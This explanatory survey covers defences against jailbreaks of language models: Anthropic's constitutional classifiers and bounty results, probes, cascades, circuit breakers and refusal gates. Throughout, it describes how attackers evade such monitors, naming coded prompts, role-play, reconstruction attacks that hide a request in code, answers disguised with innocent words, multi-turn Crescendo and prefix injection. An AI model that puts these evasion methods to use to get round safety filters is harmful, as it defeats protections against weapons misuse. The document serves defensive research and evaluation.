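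Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's jailbreak borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some questions. The other two succeeded with several jailbreaks, as HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

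The successful methods included codes, role-play, replacing suspicious words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. On the day the demonstration opened, Yuekang Li, a jailbreak researcher at the University of New South Wales, had predicted in MIT Technology Review that a capable model would understand coded text that got past the filter. The input classifier had been trained to block codes, but some coded prompts still got through. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later found other attacks that exploited the separate checks on prompts and answers, and replaced the input classifier with one that reads the whole exchange.

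The attackers had an easier task in some ways than they would in real life. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that only 0.26% of all results would have changed if the grader had worked properly.

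The demonstration gave the least favourable result of the three tests. It is also the most informative, because human attackers adapted their attempts against a system that did not refuse almost half its users.

### The cost to legitimate users

On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That increase is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. If the figure is right, a service with 10 million requests would refuse another 38,000. The improved CBRN version, at 1.74%, would refuse about 174,000. Most of the difference between the two probably comes from the range of subjects they cover, since the researchers used the same methods for both.

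Mistaken refusals affect chemists disproportionately. In 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% of the requests, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

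The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers based this estimate on Anthropic's prices and the average length of real conversations, and assumed an efficient set-up. Inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so nearly all the extra work went into reading inputs.

### How much protection this amounts to

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what partial protection is worth. Suppose that making a weapon takes *N* steps, that each must succeed, and that someone with an unguarded model has a 95% chance at each one. Their best bounty participant got full detail on six questions in ten, so they assumed that an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance of success to 50%. The average chance per step is then

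0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process with 50 steps, the overall chance falls from 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%. In the researchers' simulation, the typical reduction was about 100,000-fold.

The calculation shows why an imperfect filter can still be useful against a project with many steps, but the size of the estimated benefit depends on assumptions that Sharma and colleagues admit are crude. They treat the steps as independent and give the attacker one attempt at each. A real attacker could retry after a failure or look up the missing detail elsewhere. A universal jailbreak would also remove the protection from every step at once, and the demonstration produced one within a week.

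The results support the claim that jailbreaking the system takes substantial effort. Sharma told MIT Technology Review that the system was not "bulletproof", but that making jailbreaks take enough work would deter many people. Participants in the demonstration spent an average of about 11 hours each, and most failed. A well-funded group could spend far longer, and once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work.

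The claim also applies only to the subject the filters target. When Anthropic deployed them on Claude Opus 4, it said the new protections were not meant to address harms unrelated to CBRN weapons, stop non-universal jailbreaks, or withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the formula of a well-known nerve agent.

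## Constitutional Classifiers++ and screening of the whole exchange

When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's first system further, they found two classes of attack that exploited its separate checks on prompts and answers.

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through a longer, otherwise harmless text, such as computer code, and has the model reassemble them. No piece looks dangerous by itself, so the input classifier may let the prompt through. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. A filter can recognise some disguises, such as standard encodings, from the answer alone. Others make sense only when read with the prompt, which the output classifier did not see.

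These attacks usually make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues put the same questions through two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, the score fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Someone who cannot spot a wrong answer would get much less help from a model weakened this way. But the gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less.

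### One classifier for the prompt and the answer

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with a single exchange classifier. They did not have to train a new kind of filter, because they found that Anthropic's standard input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. It operates in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt alone, as before, and can block it immediately.
2. While the main model writes its answer, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches, together with everything that came before them.
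3. If its score passes the threshold at any point, the system stops the answer.

The system keeps the classifier's work on the prompt in memory, so it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each batch.

Screening the whole exchange helps against reconstruction attacks because the main model often has to reassemble the scattered request in its answer. The result tends to look like a code, and the classifier has learned to block codes. Screening also helps against disguised answers because the prompt usually contains the key to the disguise. An answer about food flavourings looks innocent unless the filter also reads the instruction that gave "flavouring" another meaning.

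To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions about CBRN weapons. It graded the model's answers against rubrics, as in the first bounty. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. They set both designs to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT.

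Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate filters and 2 in 226,000 queries to the system with an exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four of the 13 got the model to answer all eight questions, and participants estimated that these four took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the 2 also got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

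The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. It was built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and read both the prompts and the answers, whereas the old output classifier was a small model.

### What a cascade saves

Most traffic is harmless and easy to recognise as such, so a cascade saves money by running the expensive filter only on exchanges that a cheap one has flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study from 2025, gave the cost as

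*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of running each stage on one exchange and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes on. They left harmful exchanges out of the formula because these make up a negligible part of real traffic.

In the first cascade that Anthropic tested with human attackers, the first stage was an exchange classifier that cost about a third as much as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If the cost of running the second stage on everything is 1, the cascade costs

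0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this, or about 77%. Even if it passed on no exchanges, the total would fall only to 0.33, so a much lower total would require a first stage that uses much less compute.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. The second-stage classifier used a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and more efficient software, which together cut costs threefold. The cascade cut them by roughly another factor of two.

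A cascade refuses only if both stages flag the exchange, so an attacker needs to fool only one of them. In the earlier example of defence in depth, two filters that each missed 5% of harmful requests together let through 0.25%. A cascade with the same miss rates would let through almost 10%. Legitimate users benefit, however, because one filter's false alarm is not enough to cause a refusal.

An operator can reduce the danger by setting a low threshold for the first stage to flag an exchange. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal collections. Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this system, nearly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier, but they took an average of only 33 hours to find each one.

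The 2025 study found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its stronger classifier alone on a fixed set of examples, because the first stage removed more false alarms than real attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that this advantage might not hold against people trying to break the system. If an attacker can reliably get the weak filter to classify a prompt as safe, the prompt never reaches the strong one.

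### A probe that scores every token

For a cheaper first stage, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe on the main model's activations. It gives each token *t* the score

*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is a list of the activations at that token from every layer of the network. *W* is a list with one weight for each activation, and the dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights and the constant *b*. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a negative score means less than 50%.

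The probe takes little compute. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, it needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so during training Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over the latest 16 tokens:

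*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens each score −2 and one ambiguous word scores 10. The average is −1.25, so the probe still classifies the passage as probably harmless. Harmful content, by contrast, should produce high scores for many tokens in a row. In tests of different window lengths, 16 tokens worked about best, and much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

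### Why the training loss spares harmless openings

The probe has to make a judgement at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless passage and only one later turns harmful, that passage is labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. An ordinary loss, which penalises every wrong prediction equally, would therefore push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout the shared passage.

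Cunningham and colleagues weighted the penalties instead. For an exchange with label *y* (1 if harmful, 0 if not), the loss is

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *σ*(*z̄*ₜ))

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

BCE is the penalty for wrong estimates that Anthropic also used for its first output classifier. The weights *w*ₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's score is highest. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those positions, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

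For example, in an exchange with three positions whose averaged scores are −4, −4 and 3, the probe rates the first two positions as harmless and the last as harmful. The last position receives 99.8% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average of the three penalties.

| True label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
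| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done what its developers want by giving low scores during the innocent opening and a high score once the harm appeared. The plain average penalises those low scores heavily, but the weighted loss hardly penalises them at all. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalises it about three times as much as the plain average does. The heavier penalty suits a streaming filter, because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

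The first output classifier handled the same problem by shifting gradually from the latest score to the highest score so far. The new loss worked better for probes in a direct comparison. Averaging and weighting each helped on its own, and combining them worked best.

The label still covers the whole exchange, which limits how precisely a probe can learn which parts are harmful. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed labels at the AI company Reflection AI. They used a variant of the same loss but had a language model divide each training conversation into short chunks and label each one. They then trained pairs of otherwise identical monitors, one on chunk labels and the other on a single label per conversation.

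The monitors trained on chunk labels were much better at picking out harmful requests than those trained on a single label per exchange. In one pair they scored 0.900 against 0.641, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single labels were slightly better for judging whether a conversation contained any harm at all (0.958 against 0.947), so they may be good enough for a system that ends the conversation after a flag. A system that lets the conversation continue after the model declines would need chunk labels.

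### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used to train any classifier. They set every filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the first-stage classifier from the earlier cascade and almost as well as the second-stage one, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. A probe that read fewer layers did worse. The first probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

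Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The researchers attribute this to the probe and the Haiku classifier making more independent mistakes. Their scores ranked the attacks less similarly than those of the two separate classifiers did.

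In a cascade, the probe chose which exchanges the Haiku classifier would read. This combination let through fewer attacks than the Haiku classifier alone and cost 100 times less. The comparison favours the probe, however, because the attacks were static. People had written them against other filters and had no chance to adapt them to a probe.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* makes a stronger claim about why the combination works. It compares the activations to Claude's "gut intuitions" and argues that an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. If so, the probe would have access to information that no outside reader could recover from the text.

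*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an injected instruction. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read the activations from the same model when it reprocessed the conversation in altered form, for example with the prompt paraphrased or with the whole conversation pasted into one message. The monitors with the original activations did better, but by at most 0.014 over the strongest alternative, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

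Most of the useful information was therefore available to anyone who could run the text through the same model again. The original activations helped more when paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour, which may matter for jailbreaks because they often depend on exact wording. The experiment involved no requests about weapons, and its monitors were more complex than linear probes, so it is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's system. It suggests that the probe's main advantage is its low cost, since it reuses processing the main model has already done. That model is usually more capable than any filter an operator could afford to run on all traffic.

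Having to retrain probes for new versions of the main model partly offsets the compute they save. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that such monitors depend on how a specific version arranges its activations.

### The production system

The final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

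*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system refused whenever *z* was above 0. If the probe gave an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gave it −3, *z* would be 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the answer would continue. A low enough classifier score can therefore offset a high probe score. If the probe's score is too low to trigger the second stage, the classifier doesn't run.

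From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in a "shadow deployment", a trial on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, which is fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second stage.

The escalation rate accounts for nearly all of the saving. The probe adds almost no compute, so the system uses about 5.5% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report. The next table compares the four systems, with compute shown relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

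| System | Computing cost | Refusals in live traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic estimates that the production system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The first published system added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%, which is reasonably close to the estimate.

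The production system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% of live traffic refused by Anthropic's later version of the original two-filter design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, but that compares the new rate with the original classifiers' 0.38%, which came from a small sample. The two systems that came between the later version and the production system refused slightly less than the production system does. The rate may also be higher among scientists, because the probe alone flagged more of their harmless requests.

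Counting operations also understates a monitor's practical overhead, because the server must wait for each score before it releases the text. Alfano and colleagues measured this overhead for their monitor of about 350,000 parameters, which keeps a running memory of the conversation. With 64 simultaneous users and the monitor sharing a large model's processors, the model's throughput fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the monitor on its own processor reduced the throughput loss to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the original four.

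### Probes on long inputs and other subjects

Anthropic's comparison of filters used exchanges of up to 20,000 tokens. Google found that much longer inputs can defeat simple probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes only on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on prompts that placed the harmful request next to or among large amounts of ordinary code. Some of these prompts were around 900,000 tokens long. The table gives the results for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a filter.

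| Filter | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed when disguised as part of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first probe missed nearly all short harmful requests in texts of 900,000 tokens because they barely changed the average. Taking the highest value of a running average fixed this, but longer texts then gave the score more chances to rise by accident. Google selected a nonlinear probe that passes the activations through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest.

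The second probe in the table resembles Anthropic's in live use because both keep a running average across tokens. But Google trained it on plain averages, without the weighted loss that penalises false alarms heavily. The table is therefore a reason to test Anthropic's probe on very long inputs, but it doesn't show that the probe would fail on them.

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, in which the probe accepted or blocked a request when its score was extreme and otherwise passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 8% of requests went to Gemini, and the cascade made fewer errors overall than either filter alone, although the error bars were wide. This adds evidence for cascades from a different company, model and subject. Google has since put probes of this kind into its live products. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

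Reflection AI's monitor, also tested on cyberattacks, gave a more favourable result. In a set of long agent sessions, it caught 93.1% of the harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to act as a filter. It also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. Alfano and colleagues then replayed successful attacks that an automated attacker had developed against the unmonitored model. Counting only attacks that the monitor failed to flag, the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had received no feedback from the monitor, so the replay does not show how the monitor would perform against an attacker that could adapt to it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

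### Whether the final system is harder to break

Anthropic's evidence is stronger than a replay because people attacked the production system directly. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this system was the most robust of the four.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition, as it did in the first bounty. Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The vulnerability meets that definition, since it produced answers to at least six of the eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Nobody found a jailbreak that did this for all eight.

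The ranking of the four systems rests on very few events. Suppose vulnerabilities turn up at random, at a constant rate per query. A count of 13 is then compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 7 to 22, and a count of 1 with anything from nearly 0 to about 5.6. Dividing by the number of queries gives these rough 95% intervals:

| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
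|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

A rate of 1.5 lies within all four intervals, but systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The first and last systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally hard to break, we would expect about three of the 14 in the production system, because it received fewer queries, and it would have one or none about 15% of the time. A similar calculation for the production system and the two-stage cascade gives about 50%, so the bounty provides almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust.

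The evidence for judging whole exchanges is somewhat stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time.

Even that figure depends on the assumption that the rounds differed only in their filters. The guarded models also differed, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the system's robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. Before testing the two-stage cascade, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics, and stopped charging queries against a fixed credit. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions.

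These changes could have moved the results in either direction. The rubrics should have helped attackers, which would make the low rates for the later systems more impressive. Unlimited queries could have lowered the rates artificially, because participants with no query limit have less reason to choose each query carefully. Attempts on the production system averaged about 114 per hour of work, so participants probably automated many of them, and thousands of near-identical queries don't count as independent tests. The smaller rewards may also have discouraged people from reporting jailbreaks that worked on only six or seven questions.

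The two-stage cascade's history is the best reason for caution. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The production system went through the same kind of bounty with about a third as many queries.

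## Circuit breakers and refusal gates, which act inside the model

The probe in Anthropic's production system reads the main model's activations without changing them. Developers can also intervene in the activations. They can train the model so that activations that would lead to harmful answers no longer do so. Or they can leave the weights unchanged and add a gate, a detector that halts the model or steers it towards refusal when its activations look harmful.

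### Training harmful answers to break down

Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the model can still write the harmful answer if a jailbreak gets past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the harmful answer instead of teaching a refusal sentence. Their method changes the activations that accompany harmful text so that the model cannot continue the answer coherently.

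The training uses a circuit breaker set of harmful answers and a retain set of ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusal behavior. They also removed the users' requests from the harmful examples, because a request could trigger a refusal and the training needed text that bypasses it.

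The researchers run each example through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model they are training. If *a* stands for the activations in the frozen copy and *b* for those in the new model, the loss is

*L* = *c*ₕ × max(0, cos(*a*ₕ, *b*ₕ)) + *c*ᵣ × ‖*a*ᵣ − *b*ᵣ‖

where *h* marks harmful examples and *r* marks examples from the retain set.

The first term makes harmful answers break down. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the original activations were (3, 4), leaving them unchanged would give the full penalty, and turning them to (4, −3) would give none. The maximum keeps training from pushing them past a right angle.

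The second term preserves ordinary behaviour. It measures the distance between the old and new activations, so any change on harmless text adds to the loss. At step *t* of *T*, the weights of the two terms are

*c*ₕ = *α*(1 − *t*/2*T*) and *c*ᵣ = *αt*/2*T*

with *α* a constant. Only the first term counts at the start, and the two count equally by the end.

For Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues applied this loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained small adapters instead of all the weights. The finished model needs no more compute to run than the original.

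### The first results

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B in six of the ten tests and the average across all ten.

| Test | Refusal training only | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Prompts refined by another language model | 18.7% | 7.5% |
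| Suffix optimised with gradients | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Harmful answer already begun for the model | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Activations altered to suppress refusal | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% |

On Mistral 7B, the average fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. Both models kept almost all of their general ability. In a separate test of tool use, circuit breakers cut harmful actions by more than 80%, even when the attacker forced the model to begin its answer with a tool call.

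However, false refusals increased. On harmless conversations from WildChat, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. On a service with 10 million harmless requests, Llama's increase would mean about 400,000 more refusals.

The protection also depended on which harms the training covered. When Zou and colleagues trained models on one category of harm at a time, each model best resisted requests in the category it was trained on. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime.

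### The same answer after a longer conversation

Zou and colleagues argued that circuit breakers should work against unfamiliar attacks because the activations that produce a harmful answer do not depend on the attack that elicits it. If so, a developer would need to cover only the harmful answers, not every attack that could elicit them.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the same circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B against Crescendo, a jailbreak that spreads a request over a conversation. Each message builds on the model's last answer, and none is openly harmful. One language model wrote the messages and another judged the answers. They ran 20 attacks for each of ten harmful objectives, and 54.2% succeeded. The success rate against the original Llama model was only slightly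 higher.

To find out why, the Microsoft researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand. They then fed each final answer back through the model with different amounts of the earlier conversation. The answer's wording stayed the same, so any change in its activations had to come from what preceded it. The activations resembled those of the harmful training examples when the answer followed a direct harmful request, but mostly resembled those of the harmless examples when it followed the full conversation.

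A classifier trained on these activations showed the same pattern. It correctly labelled 99.9% of the tokens in new single-turn examples. But as the researchers restored more of the conversation, it classified fewer tokens of the jailbroken answer as harmful, and the largest drop usually came with the first restored exchange. The activations behind a harmful answer therefore depend on how the attacker obtained it.

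The result was nearly the same when the researchers pasted the whole conversation into one user message. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models are poor at tracking who wrote a passage. It also suggests that the innocent-looking context matters rather than the number of turns itself.

The original tests all used a single exchange, so their low average success rate was poor evidence about longer conversations, and Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn use. The tests were otherwise varied, and several of the attacks were optimised against the model, so the difference between static and adaptive attacks does not fully explain the gap between 3.8% and 54.2%.

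The two percentages are not directly comparable. Each automated attack could take up to ten turns and retract and retry up to ten messages, and the judge model's verdicts did not always match the researchers' definition of success. The comparison with the original Llama model is more reliable because both models were tested the same way, and the circuit breakers made little difference in that comparison.

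The single-turn results may also have overstated how well circuit breakers resist attackers with full access to the model. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reached a 100% attack success rate with such access in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

### Gates that halt the answer

The simplest gate stops the model when a detector fires. Zou and colleagues built two such gates to compare with the circuit breakers, using the same examples. If the activations of any token in the answer looked harmful, the gate replaced the answer with a refusal. They set the thresholds so that each gate refused 6.2% of harmless conversations, the same rate as the circuit-breaker model.

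| Safeguard on Llama 3 8B | Average attack success in five tests |
|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 32.6% |
| Gate with a linear probe | 9.0% |
| Gate with a small neural network | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.1% |

The gates provided most of the benefit without changing the weights. But the attackers did not know about the probes or optimise against them, so the gates faced an easier test than the circuit breakers. Bullwinkel and colleagues' classifier also shows that a detector can be almost perfect on single prompts and still miss the same content at the end of a conversation. A gate probably needs to be trained on multi-turn attacks to catch them.

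In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) use a classifier to stop adversarial prompts before the model writes anything. The classifier reads the activations in one chosen layer at the last token of the prompt, then either returns a refusal or lets the model continue. They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. On Llama 2, eight types of attack never succeeded, and a ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. Without the gate, success rates for the nine types ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged about 43%.

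These figures probably overstate the protection. The 94,320 prompts the researchers collected for studying activations included all nine types of attack, so the test mostly measured whether the classifier recognised familiar ones. The classifier also seems to have recognised the form of a jailbreak more than the harm in the request, at least in the early layers. At Llama 2's first layer, where the network has done very little processing, it caught 100% of the attacks of eight types but only 53% of plainly worded harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, it caught 99.5% of the plain requests.

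A detector that relies on form would also block harmless prompts written in an unusual style. Mia and colleagues took their harmless training examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They set aside 200 harmless prompts for evaluation but reported no false-refusal rate, only attack success, detection and speed. They left adaptive attacks to future work.

### Gates that steer towards refusal

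A gate can also let the model continue while pushing its activations towards refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, did this in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with several different designs. They relied on earlier work showing that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this refusal direction, they averaged the activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, took the difference and scaled it to a length of 1:

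*û* = (*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)) / ‖*μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)‖

A linear probe scores the prompt once. If the score passes a threshold, the gate changes the activations *y* in several layers, for every token of the answer, to

*y* + *gû*

where *g* sets the strength of the push. For example, if the two averages were (5, 1) and (1, −2), their difference would be (4, 3) and *û* would be (0.8, 0.6). A gate with a strength of 4 would then add (3.2, 2.4) to the activations.

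Pushing activations towards "harmful" makes a model safer because refusal training has linked those activations to refusing, so the method needs a model that already refuses. On Codestral-Mamba 7B, a coding model with little safety training, the detector flagged every jailbroken harmful prompt, but pushing the activations never produced a coherent refusal.

The gate worked best against prefix injection, a jailbreak that gets the model to begin its answer as if it had agreed to help. On Falcon-Mamba 7B, the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 prompts in three runs. The table gives results from single runs on this and other models.

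| Model | Attack | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Prefix injection | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | Role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prefix injection | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Prefix injection | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Fictional framing | 96.5% | 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Role-play | 63.5% | 78.0% |
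| RWKV-6 7B | Prefix injection | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Zamba2 7B | Prefix injection | 31.7% | 0.0% |

Role-play attacks were harder to stop, and the gate made them more effective on Mistral. On Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 steered answers opened with a refusal, but some then went back to helping. Much the same combination of a refusal-like sentence and harmful content fooled Feng and colleagues' guard models.

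The result also depends on where a developer measures the refusal direction. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total and passes that total to the next layer. Bosco and Srinivasan got useful directions by measuring the contributions separately. When they measured the direction in the running total, as an earlier gate called CAST does, pushing the model along it usually produced repetitive nonsense. Even at CAST's best setting, 41% of prefix injections succeeded on Falcon-Mamba.

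### What steering adds to detection

The detector keeps false refusals down. When Bosco and Srinivasan steered Falcon-Mamba on every prompt, it refused 86% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. With the detector, it refused 12%, the same as with no gate. That test was easy because they had trained the detector on prompts of the same kind. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 21%, and the model's refusal rate rose from 32.5% to 46.3%.

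Training only on plainly worded prompts also caused false alarms, which supports the doubt about GUARD-SLM. An early version of the detector flagged 78% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests when they were worded like jailbreaks. After the researchers added such prompts to the training data as harmless examples, it flagged none. The same fix failed at one of the two places in Zamba2 where they tried it.

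Bosco and Srinivasan found that steering the model with their gate worked no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired. Both methods blocked every attack, and the fixed refusal rejected 47.5% of the harder harmless set, almost the same rate as the gate. Bosco and Srinivasan present the gate as evidence about where refusal is located in a network, not as a better defence.

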